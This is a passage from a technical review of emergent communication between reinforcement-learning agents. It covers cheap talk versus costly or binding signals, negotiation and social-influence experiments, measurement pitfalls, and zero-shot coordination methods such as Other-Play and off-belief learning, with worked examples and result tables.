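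### Why the arms failed to learn a code

The learned code may have failed because four symbols are too few to express a good code, because training didn't find one, or because the agents found one and then lost it. The designed code rules out the first explanation, since it also used four symbols and nearly always worked.

To separate the other two, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from the final networks of pairs that had used the designed code. The receivers in these pairs already responded to symbols, but a script had chosen the symbols, so the senders had never learned to do it. With this warm start, average success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, two got worse and seven stayed the same. The agents could therefore keep a good code during further training, so the main difficulty is discovering one.

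This fits the joint exploration problem, since a trained listener gives the speaker an immediate reason to be informative.

The warm start gave the pairs other advantages. They inherited both arms' movement skills and the network that estimated future rewards, and they trained for 15 million steps on top of the 15 million already used to train those networks. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that the rise of 0.295 reflects all of this together. A run that inherited the movement skills but had to learn to listen from scratch would show how much the listener contributed.

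### What the robot results imply for grids

All three are continuous-control tasks, in which robots apply graded forces 40 times a second in a physics simulator. Agents in a typical grid world move one cell at a time and cannot feel a partner pulling on an object. Neither the success rates nor the finding that rigid handles make messages unnecessary can therefore predict what would happen in a grid maze.

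The closest equivalent in a grid is a partner or a movable block that both agents can see. The mazes of Kalinowska and colleagues had neither, because the speaker had no body in the maze. The task with the aerial robot was similar in this respect, and free messages worked well in both. But agents without such coupling don't always learn a code. The agents in Hill and colleagues' grid also shared no object, and those that had to invent a code failed in most episodes.

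A grid version of the experiment would be fairly simple to build. Two agents could push a block to a target that only one of them knows. They would have the same four free symbols in every version, while the designer varies whether the uninformed agent can see the block and its partner. Runs without the symbols in each version would measure how much the block and the partner's movements reveal on their own.

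## What changes when the agents have interests of their own?

In most of the experiments described so far, the agents shared a reward, so no speaker could gain by misleading its listener. A self-interested agent's messages may be false, so its listener has to learn whether to believe them as well as what they mean. Cheap talk can then convey less, and in several experiments self-interested agents did not use it. They did better when proposals bound the proposer, and when they received an extra reward for influencing one another. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found that most studies use fully cooperative agents, and that only one had agents competing for rewards with no common goal.

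### How precise a free message can be

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender that has information and a receiver that must act on it. In the standard example, the sender sees a number θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action y and loses (y − θ)², so it wants y to equal θ. The sender loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to equal θ + b, where the bias b measures the conflict of interest.

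Even a small bias makes exact reporting unstable. Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and the receiver believes whatever it hears. A sender that sees 0.4 will report 0.5. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.1, the sender will report 0.6, and so on. Coarse reporting can be stable because a sender can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may lead the receiver to choose an action too high even for the sender.

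The receiver responds to each category with its midpoint. A sender at the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between them, so the action it wants, b above the boundary, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width L, the widths add up to

NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since L must be above zero, N categories are possible only if

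2bN(N − 1) < 1.

Garrido-Merchán works this out for three values of b. At 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the sender can use at most three. At 0.1, it is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the sender can use at most two. At 0.25, it is exactly 1 for two messages, and it must be below 1, so only babbling is possible. The table also gives the categories and the receiver's average loss, which follow from the same equations.

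| Bias b | Most messages | Categories | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, a sender that sees 0.29 wants the receiver to choose 0.39. The receiver will choose 0.15 if told "low" and 0.65 if told "high". Because 0.15 is slightly closer to 0.39, the sender truthfully says "low".

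The formula does not include the number of available symbols, so two agents with a bias of 0.1 could distinguish only two categories even with a thousand symbols. Because the formula sets only an upper limit, Garrido-Merchán goes too far in concluding that channel capacities measured between agents with conflicting rewards really measure the conflict. Agents with identical interests also often fail to find a code, so a channel that carries no information does not show how far two agents' interests diverge. The exact limits also depend on the example's assumptions about the state and the losses, and on the agents meeting only once.

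### Costs and commitments that make messages credible

As Spence's job market illustrated, a cost makes a message credible only if it deters dishonest senders more than honest ones. But honest signals can leave everyone worse off. In that example, the employer pays 1 to workers it believes to be less productive and 2 to the others. Suppose 30 per cent of workers are less productive. Without signals, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.7. With signals, the less productive workers get 1. The others get 2, but their schooling costs them more than 0.5, so they keep less than 1.5. Both groups end up with less than 1.7 because schooling reveals who is productive but doesn't make anyone more productive. In a cooperative task, information can also prevent mistakes, so a designer would have to compare that benefit with the cost of the signals.

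Spence points out that signalling costs can make signals credible where reputation can't, because the people involved rarely deal with each other. A job applicant, for example, meets few employers and has little reason to build a reputation for honesty. Agents that meet repeatedly may not need costly signals, since a listener can stop believing a partner that has lied.

Binding a sender can also make its messages credible, though the receiver does not always benefit. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A prosecutor who wants convictions would get none without an investigation, and would convict 30 per cent of defendants with a perfectly accurate one. Suppose the prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that reports every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the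 innocent ones as guilty. Out of 100 defendants, it accuses 60, of whom 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts them all. The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as if everyone had been acquitted. Only the prosecutor benefits, even though the reports are informative and change the judge's decisions.

### Free symbols and binding proposals in negotiation

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, compared cheap talk with binding messages. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent values a unit of each item at between 0 and 10 and knows only its own values. The agents take turns either accepting their partner's last proposal or making a new one. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, because a fixed limit had let one agent wait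 until the end and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

The agents could see each other's proposals, exchange strings of free symbols, do both, or do neither. In all four conditions they made proposals, and an accepted proposal determined the division. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to accept or refuse its partner's proposal without seeing it.

Cao and colleagues trained pairs of self-interested agents and pairs that shared a reward, with 20 random seeds per condition. They scored each game by dividing the two agents' combined reward by the highest combined reward possible. The table shows the range of the middle half of the scores.

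| Channel | Self-interested pairs | Pairs with a shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Free symbols | 0.61–0.94 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Binding proposals | 0.81–0.95 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Both | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–1.00 |

Self-interested pairs gained nothing from free symbols. They averaged 0.75 with the symbols and 0.77 with no communication, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in both cases. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. They averaged 0.87 with both proposals and symbols.

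The combined score understates how much proposals helped, because it ignores how the agents share the reward. In one game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. If A had taken everything, the pair would have earned 76 of a possible 77 points, with nothing for B. Using visible proposals, B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, then gave up one of the cherries, which was worth 3 to B and 7 to A. That division gave A 37 points and B 35, although the combined score was lower, at 0.94 of the maximum.

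When agents could see each other's proposals, each received more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. When the proposals were hidden and the agents exchanged free symbols instead, they asked for everything on every turn, and which of them got it varied at random. This is probably because an agent that cannot see a proposal cannot refuse it for being greedy, so its partner has no reason to ask for less. A free message could promise a generous division, but the listener could not check the promise before accepting.

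Proposals worked better even though they were no more costly to send than symbols. Every turn without an agreement brought the pair closer to the limit, but this was true in all four conditions. Proposals helped because they showed an agent an offer that its partner could not withdraw once the agent accepted it.

The game also fixed the meaning of proposals, while the agents had to invent a meaning for the symbols. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this fixed meaning from the effect of proposals being binding. A further condition could separate them by letting agents announce a division in the same format as a proposal but remain free to submit a different one. If the announcements failed, proposals probably succeeded because they were binding.

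Pairs with a shared reward did best with free symbols, averaging 0.99 compared with 0.95 without communication, and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.02. The agent that moved second became the speaker and the other became the listener. A classifier trained on the messages identified the second agent's values 81 per cent of the time and the first agent's 26 per cent, where chance was 20 per cent. For self-interested pairs, the figures were 25 and 21 per cent.

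Proposals did not help pairs with a shared reward when the turn limit was random. These pairs averaged 0.93 with proposals, slightly less than with no channel. When they always had ten turns, they did better with proposals than without communication, apparently because they had time to use early proposals as a code for their values. Pairs with both channels scored 0.92. In principle, they could have done at least as well as pairs with symbols alone, so Cao and colleagues attribute the lower score to a failure of training.

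Prosocial agents, which are rewarded for the combined total, are also easy to exploit. In another experiment, a self-interested agent trained with ten partners, one or five of them prosocial. With free symbols alone, it took 97 to 100 per cent of its own maximum reward from the prosocial partners. With proposals alone, it took 76 to 88 per cent if it could not tell its partners apart. Giving each partner a name tag mainly helped it to take more, raising the figure to at least 95 per cent.

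### Partial conflict

Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that agents must be cooperative for a language to emerge. They cite Crawford and Sobel's model as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. But in the example above, communication disappears only when the bias reaches 0.25, and coarse messages are still possible at smaller biases.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) supports this more gradual view. In its sender-receiver game, the designer can vary the degree of conflict. Agents trained with standard methods learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. The paper also revisits the negotiation game and concludes that communication emerged only if both agents benefited. Competing agents also learned to communicate in a modified version of that game.

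When each agent learns from its own reward, a speaker keeps sending informative messages only if they raise its reward, and a listener keeps responding only if responding raises its own. In a negotiation, an agent that reveals which items it wants may get more of them, but its partner also learns that it needs to offer little else. If the second effect is stronger, the speaker learns to stay vague, even when the information would help the pair.

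### A reward for influencing others

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) changed the incentive to communicate while keeping messages free to send. In its two gridworlds, five self-interested agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many at once. Each agent can earn more in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all of them do better if they cooperate.

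At every step, each agent chose an action and also sent a symbol, which the others saw on the next step. In the plain cheap talk condition, agents learned what to send only from their own apples. In the other condition, they received a further reward when a message changed what others did. For each listener, this reward compares the listener's action probabilities after the actual message with its average probabilities over all the messages the speaker could have sent:

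influence = Σ p(action | message) × ln [p(action | message) / p(action)].

Suppose a speaker sends one of two equally likely symbols, and a listener goes to the river with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The listener's average probability of going is 0.5, so the speaker's influence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the listener ignores the symbols, the influence is zero.

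Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training in both games. In Harvest, agents with plain cheap talk barely learned to coordinate. In Cleanup, the best results came when agents learned to choose messages using only the influence reward.

Jaques and colleagues argue that this should produce useful messages because listeners still acted to collect apples and could ignore any symbol, so a speaker could gain influence only by sending something that helped the listener. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

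The correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison of rewards. A run in which training went well could produce both responsive listeners and high rewards, even if the messages didn't cause the rewards. The argument about listeners also assumes that they have learned when to ignore a message. A listener that is usually right to trust a speaker can still sometimes be misled, and one that gains nothing on balance may still respond, like the judge in the prosecutor example. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would have lost its influence. They note that this may not hold for agents that meet only once.

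As Garrido-Merchán points out, the influence reward also leaves babbling possible, because a speaker cannot influence listeners that ignore every message. The reward helps only once listeners start responding, and it may then strengthen useless responses too, as it seems to have done in the digit task of Eccles and colleagues.

In an experiment without a message channel, Jaques and colleagues rewarded an agent for influencing others through its movements. In the game Cleanup, the agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent that saw it move could infer that an apple had appeared, even without seeing the apple. Standing still the rest of the time gave up little, since there was nothing to collect.

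### Messages that carry information but change nothing

A message can reveal what its sender is about to do and still have no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues found this in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), using simple games between agents with partly conflicting interests. Each agent has two, four or eight actions, and a table lists both agents' rewards for every combination. Both see the table, exchange free messages and then act at the same time.

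When the payoff table never changed, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on one action each, or kept switching actions if their interests were completely opposed. When the researchers drew a new table for every round, a partner's next action became harder to predict and the messages became informative. In the smallest game, for example, one agent clearly signalled which action it was about to take.

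Lowe and colleagues tested whether the messages mattered by changing only the message and recording how the listener's action probabilities changed, much as Wolff and colleagues later did in Pong. In a separate test, Lowe and colleagues trained agents with every message replaced by a random one, so nothing the speaker sent could affect the listener.

| Actions per agent | Link between messages and the sender's actions | Same, with random replacements | Same, with separate networks | Games in which changing the message had almost no effect |
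|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

The messages were just as informative when they could not reach the listener, so the agents had not developed them to communicate. The link between message and action was a side effect of the network's design. The two shared a set of layers, which learned to sort situations by the action they called for. Any message computed from those layers was likely to reflect the action, even if training never adjusted the part that produced messages. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent separate networks for acting and talking, the link nearly disappeared.

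Listeners could have used these accidental signals but had little need to, because the messages were mostly redundant. When the researchers trained a further network to predict an agent's action, it did almost as well from the reward table alone as from the table and the message together. Giving agents a memory of the previous five rounds did not change the result. Cao and colleagues had suggested that repeated play might make free messages more credible, but it cannot help much if the message adds nothing to what the listener already sees.

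These findings limit what some of the results from Cleanup and Harvest can show. Jaques and colleagues report that influence-trained agents sent more consistent messages about their own actions, but their agents used shared layers for actions and messages, so that consistency alone does not show communication. They also report that agents with plain cheap talk showed almost no coordination between one agent's symbol and another's next action. Their measure averages over all situations, and Lowe and colleagues show that such averages can miss real listening. Suppose a speaker always announces its action truthfully, and the listener's best reply to each message is its first action in half of all games and its second in the other half. The listener uses every message, yet over many games its actions look unrelated to the messages. Changing the message within a single game would reveal its effect.

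Switching off the channel after training is a poor substitute for this test, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. An agent may do worse when every message it receives becomes zero, even if those messages never carried any information. Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of changed messages alongside other evidence, such as whether agents trained with a channel get higher rewards than agents trained without one. Their version of the test measures only the effect on the listener's next action, so it would miss a message that matters several steps later.

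When agents' interests conflict, a message shown to influence its receiver may still benefit only its sender. *Emergent Communication under Competition* therefore distinguishes communication from manipulation. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would also have to compare each agent's reward with and without the messages.

### What happens when agents copy successful signals

Evolutionary models address a related question about whole populations. Their agents follow simple strategies and tend to copy strategies that earn more, so the models leave out the difficulty of getting neural networks to invent a code. They are useful for testing the common intuitions that free promises are worthless between self-interested agents and that making signals costly makes them trustworthy.

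Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, modelled agents that can signal an intention to cooperate before they choose whether to do so. Two agents that cooperate earn 1 each, and two that defect earn 0. If only one cooperates, it loses r and its partner earns 1 + r. The model has four strategies:

| Strategy | Signals? | Cooperates? | Pays a reasoning cost γ? |
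|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Always | No |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Only with partners that signal | Yes |
| Silent defector | No | Never | No |
| Deceiver | Yes | Never | Yes |

When any agent could meet any other and copying strongly favoured higher earners, cooperation died out, but it often survived on a lattice, where agents interact only with their four neighbours. The payoffs suggest why. Deceivers can exploit conditional cooperators, but once deceivers mostly meet each other, silent defectors do better because they avoid the reasoning cost, γ. Silent defectors gain nothing from conditional cooperators, which refuse to cooperate with them. A lone conditional cooperator among silent defectors earns less than they do, since it loses γ in each interaction and gains nothing. But if one of its four neighbours is also a conditional cooperator, it earns a total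 of 1 − 4γ, which exceeds the defectors' 0 when γ is below 0.25.

Signals in this model are free, but a deceiver bears a reasoning cost, γ, that an unconditional cooperator sending the same signal does not, much like the difference in cost that Spence requires. When Song and colleagues set γ to zero, cooperation on the lattice survived only if the temptation to defect was very small (r ≤ 0.02). With r at 0.2, deceivers took over when γ was zero, cooperators survived alongside defectors when γ was moderate, and silent defectors took over once γ exceeded about 0.27. In this model, then, free signals can support cooperation between neighbours, but mostly when lying carries some cost.

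A follow-up, *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), added the other four possible strategies and let agents sometimes switch to a random one. On three kinds of network, cooperation was highest when agents switched at random about once per thousand updates, which was enough to break up settled groups of defectors. In populations where anyone could meet anyone, free signals still failed to support cooperation.

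Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) tested costly signals in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Agents could send any of 100 signals, each with a fixed cost of up to 0.5, the same for every sender. The signals had no meaning at the start. Each agent had a rule that determined which signals it would cooperate in response to, and both the signals and the rules evolved.

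In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the partner does, costly signals spread when other agents happened to respond to them by cooperating. Defectors then adopted the same signals and exploited the agents that trusted them, until the signals stopped working and others replaced them. The costs were too low to prevent this. In the model, persuading a partner to cooperate is worth 3 to a cooperator and 4 to a defector, so even the most costly signal benefits both if it works, and benefits the defector more. Cooperation survived at a moderate level, but in most encounters at least one agent defected. Cooperation was more common on a lattice, where neighbours tended to respond to the same signals.

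The result was different in the Stag Hunt, where an agent does best to cooperate if its partner does. Nearly all agents ended up cooperating and using a small set of mostly cheap signals. Once a signal had come to mean cooperation, no agent gained by abusing it, so the agents did not need a costlier one.

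## Which messages work with a partner the agent has never met?

Agents that learn to communicate together usually cannot communicate with agents from another training run, even if both runs used the same method. A cheap-talk symbol works only if both agents happened to learn the same meaning for it. Agents that have never met do better with messages they can interpret from the environment, even if these take more effort to send. They can also arrive at the same code separately if some signals take more effort than others and some meanings come up more frequently, but learning algorithms often fail to find that code.

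### Why separately trained pairs disagree

As in the two-state game, separate runs may produce different codes that work equally well. With four symbols for four equally likely meanings, there are 24 such codes, and two agents that each learned one at random will agree on a symbol's meaning a quarter of the time.

Let J(s, r) be the average score of sender s with receiver r. The self-play scores of two runs are J(s₁, r₁) and J(s₂, r₂), and their cross-play score is the average of J(s₁, r₂) and J(s₂, r₁). The gap between self-play and cross-play shows how much the agents rely on conventions that only their own partners know.

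Chauhan and Bera measured this gap in their task with an aerial robot and a ground vehicle, using all 600 ordered pairings of 25 separate runs. Average success fell from 98.0 per cent in self-play to 14.4 per cent in cross-play. The scripted vehicle succeeded 24 per cent of the time by picking an area at random, so using a stranger's messages was less successful than guessing without any.

Renaming the symbols would have closed the gap if the codes had differed only in which symbol stood for which meaning, but the best single renaming for each pairing recovered only 17.3 per cent of it. A separate renaming for each of four contexts recovered 14.7 per cent, although two of the contexts had fewer than ten steps of data on average. Even a scrambled renaming, used as a control, recovered 8.6 per cent. Chauhan and Bera conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 77 per cent of the gap remained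 under the best renaming they could construct. The symbols carried information about both the goal's area and the direction the vehicle should turn. If different runs mixed the two differently, no renaming could translate between their codes.

Two agents that always succeed together may still disagree about what a signal means. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents that sometimes sent signals and sometimes received them. The sender saw the reward but not the receiver's action. Suppose agents X and Y use the same signal for different states, and each responds correctly to the other. A newcomer would have to respond to that signal in one way for X and in another for Y. Receivers in this experiment could not take the sender's identity into account, and groups with such misunderstandings failed to coordinate reliably with new partners.

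The problem disappeared when at least three agents all interacted during training, because each receiver then had to understand at least two senders. This gives a group one shared code, but a separately trained group could still settle on a different one.

### The light and the barrier

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) designed a game with both a free symbol and a costly grounded message. Alice sees a pet, and Bob tries to guess whether it is a cat or a dog. The pair earns 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light for free, give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or leave and end the game with a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

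| Alice's choice | Bob uses the same code | Bob uses the reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | −10 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | 5 |
| Leave | 1 | 1 |

If Bob guesses according to his own code, and the two codes match with probability p, the light earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This exceeds the 5 from removing the barrier only if p is above 0.75. If the two codes are equally common, p is 0.5 and using the light earns Alice 0 on average, less than she would get by leaving.

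A mild preference among designers for one code would not make the light worthwhile. If a share q of agents use one code and the rest use the other, two randomly chosen agents match with probability q² + (1 − q)². This reaches 0.75 only when q is about 0.85.

Removing the barrier would be worthwhile even with a much larger penalty. With a penalty of c, removing it earns 10 − c, which is more than leaving earns as long as c is below 9. The penalty is the same whichever pet Alice sees, so Bob can't infer the pet from it. The message works with strangers because Bob can see the pet.

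Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs with ordinary self-play and then tested every Alice with every Bob. About half the combinations earned 10 and the others earned −10. No pair had learned to remove the barrier, because agents that train together can earn twice as much by using the light instead.

### Off-belief learning

Lo and colleagues used off-belief learning to keep hints from taking on a meaning too early. The method starts from a fixed policy π₀, which usually acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁. When choosing an action, the agent assumes that π₀ produced all earlier actions and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

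In the pet game, if Bob sees the light on, he assumes that Alice acted at random, so a cat and a dog remain equally likely. Guessing would earn 0 on average, so he declines and earns 0.5. If Alice has removed the barrier, he can see the pet and guess correctly, whatever her reason for removing it. Alice expects Bob to behave this way, so she expects 0.5 from switching on the light, 1 from leaving and 5 from removing the barrier. All ten pairs trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 in both self-play and cross-play.

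In ordinary training, what the light means to Bob depends on how Alice uses it, and how Alice uses it depends on what it means to Bob. Off-belief learning breaks this circle by fixing Bob's interpretation in advance. If Q(a) is the value of an action a under these assumptions, the new policy chooses a with probability proportional to

exp(Q(a) / T),

where T is a "temperature" that makes choices more random as it rises. Hu and colleagues prove that each combination of π₀ and T leads to exactly one policy, so separate runs should in principle reach the same one.

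The distinction between past and future actions is essential. Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which trains an agent to respond to a partner that always acts at random. If Bob chose at random among the two guesses and declining, he would earn about 0.17 on average whether or not he could see the pet. Alice would therefore lose almost 5 by removing the barrier, and agents trained this way took the reward of 1 for leaving instead.

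Some conventions are useful, and off-belief learning can add them gradually. Each level of training after the first uses the previous level's policy as π₀. In Hanabi, a first-level agent told that a card is green learns only that it is green, which *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes as reading actions for little more than their literal content. A second-level agent assumes that its partner was trying to be useful, so it can also draw conclusions from the choice of hint. In theory all runs add the same conventions, but in the pet game small errors grew at higher levels and the runs began to diverge.

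### Training with relabelled partners

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had taken a different approach. Their method, Other-Play, requires the designer to list the game's symmetries, meaning ways of relabelling its states and actions that leave the game unchanged. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose labels have changed at random in one of these ways. It learns the policy that maximises

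E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling of the partner's policy.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination gives the example of two strangers who must choose the same one of ten levers. A match on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1.0, and a match on the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and get an average reward of 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that remains distinguishable when the levers are relabelled.

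Other-Play should also find the barrier strategy in the pet game, although the 2021 experiment did not test it. Swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout leaves the game unchanged, so a code based on the light would earn 10 with half of the relabelled partners and −10 with the rest. Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries, but it has trouble with the lever game because both players choose at once. "Off-Belief Learning" suggests treating one player as moving first, unseen by the other. The second player would then assume that the first chose at random and have no reason to prefer any one of the nine better levers, so the pair would still earn only about 0.11.

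Other-Play also allows conventions that don't depend on a symmetry. In Hanabi, colours are interchangeable with each other but not with ranks. Agents can therefore agree that a hint about rank means "play this card" without breaking any symmetry, and Other-Play agents consistently did so. They scored only 4.05 out of 25 with an agent that used colour hints for this purpose, while fourth-level off-belief agents scored 21.78 with the same agent.

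The table gives other two-player Hanabi scores from the 2021 paper. SAD is an earlier self-play method, and its agents used different neural networks, so the comparison with them is rough.

| Method | Same run | Separate runs | Partner that imitates human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
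| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents without conventions gave up about three points in self-play, but lost almost nothing when they changed partners.

Cross-play usually pairs agents trained by separate runs of the same program, so they may be more alike than real strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this by training Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the program on Yokai, another cooperative card game. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. They did not test off-belief learning.

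Partners that learned by a different method are harder to work with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hanabi agents trained with a strong reward for unpredictable behaviour scored 24.43 in cross-play but only 11.64 with bots trained on human games. Fourth-level off-belief agents scored slightly lower in cross-play (23.76) but much higher with the bots (19.70). A high cross-play score therefore does not guarantee that an agent can work with strangers in general.

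### Signals that differ in cost

Costs can make a code predictable if they differ between signals. Suppose that 70 per cent of the pets are cats and that switching the light on costs 0.1. Leaving it off for cats and switching it on for dogs costs 0.03 on average, while the reversed code costs 0.07. Two strangers who both look for the best code should therefore choose the first. If cats and dogs were equally common, both codes would cost 0.05, and if the light were free, both would cost nothing, so in either case the strangers could not use cost to choose between them.

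Bullard, Meier and colleagues tested this idea in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), with signals that used different amounts of energy. Senders had ten signals for five meanings. The meanings followed a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the kth most common meaning is proportional to 1/k, so they occurred about 44, 22, 15, 11 and 9 per cent of the time. The best code gives the lowest-energy signal to the most common meaning, the next lowest to the second most common, and so on.

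Five pairs of agents trained with the energy cost and five trained without it. Both groups scored 0.97 in self-play. In cross-play, the pairs trained without the cost scored 0.15 and those trained with it scored 0.58. This is a large improvement, but a receiver that ignored the signals and always named the most common meaning would have scored 0.44.

Bullard and colleagues then had simulated robot arms communicate through movement, which is much harder because many different movements use the same energy. Receivers could not understand senders from other pairs, so the researchers trained an outside observer on some senders and tested it on others. The table shows the observer's success rate when it saw the whole movement and when it received only the energy used.

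| Meanings | Always naming the most common | Observer sees the movement | Observer receives the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The senders had largely learned to use energy as a code, but the observer rarely inferred this code from their movements. Training the arms to save energy before they learned to communicate raised the observer's success with ten meanings from 0.30 to 0.56. It made little difference with five meanings, where the observer did only as well as it would have by always naming the most common one.

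Scores also fell as the number of meanings grew, partly because rare meanings have similar frequencies. If two signals differ by one unit of energy, giving the lower-energy one to the second most common meaning instead of the most common wastes 0.22 units per message on average. The same mistake with the fourth and fifth most common meanings wastes 0.022 units, so the learner gains a tenth as much by correcting it. In the experiment, the signals for the rarer meanings often ended up in the wrong order.

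Signals with equal costs create another problem, which Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*. In their harder task, one of 17 signals was the cheapest and the other 16 formed four groups of four with equal costs. Agents trained in self-play scored 0.95 with their own partners and 0.24 with strangers. Keeping only the best-trained pairs raised the score with strangers to 0.57.

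The score probably rose no further because 0.58 is what strangers can expect from the lowest-cost code. That code uses the unique signal for the most common meaning and the four signals in the next group for the others. Strangers would agree on the first meaning but match on each of the others only a quarter of the time, for an expected score of 0.44 + 0.56/4, or 0.58.

Other-Play solves this by treating the four signals in a group as one. Agents then have to use a different group for each meaning, which takes more energy, but they scored 0.93 with both familiar partners and strangers. Bullard and colleagues' method, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, matched this score without being given a list of symmetries. It trains several pairs separately, looks for relabellings that turn one pair's policy into another's, and uses them for a round of Other-Play. It repeats these steps until agents do as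 well with strangers as with their own partners.

The researchers also removed the differences in cost and frequency in turn. These are the cross-play scores for Quasi-Equivalence Discovery:

| | Equally common meanings | Unequally common meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Free signals | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Signals with different costs | 0.20 | 0.93 |

With five equally common meanings, guessing would score 0.20. These results support the idea that strangers need both differences, at least in a small game where the whole task is a single signal.

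The energy costs depend on the signal rather than the sender, so the signals are not costly in Spence's sense. The costs also differ from the flat message penalties in Kalinowska and colleagues' mazes. A flat penalty might help strangers agree on what silence means, but it could not help them agree on which of the other symbols means "left". Situated requests have the same limitation, since asking takes one step whatever the answer is.

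### Partners who have time to adapt

In the pet game, Alice and Bob meet only once. If they played several rounds, they could try the light and learn from the result. Suppose both know that Bob will reverse his interpretation after a wrong guess. The first round earns 0 on average and every later round earns 10, so n rounds earn 10(n − 1), compared with 5n for removing the barrier each time. The light is better over three or more rounds.

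Off-belief learning treats earlier actions as random, so it discards any convention that forms during play, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. They consider this better than relying on an arbitrary code, but neither approach is ideal with a partner that can adapt.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) designed *OvercookedV2*, a set of cooperative kitchen tasks, partly to test coordination with new partners. Agents have different information, and some layouts require them to work out a protocol with a new partner during the game. In the six layouts that Chirra and colleagues later used for comparison, ordinary self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 with their own partners, but between −81 and 40 with partners from other runs (cross-play). Other-Play agents averaged between −11 and 62 in cross-play. Off-belief learning did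 much worse in Yokai than in Hanabi. In the nine-card version of Yokai where agents had perfect memory, it scored 2.8 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) extends Other-Play by letting agents see what their partners are attending to. Two agents that have never met and must pick the same card out of five can then use each other's attention to agree on one.

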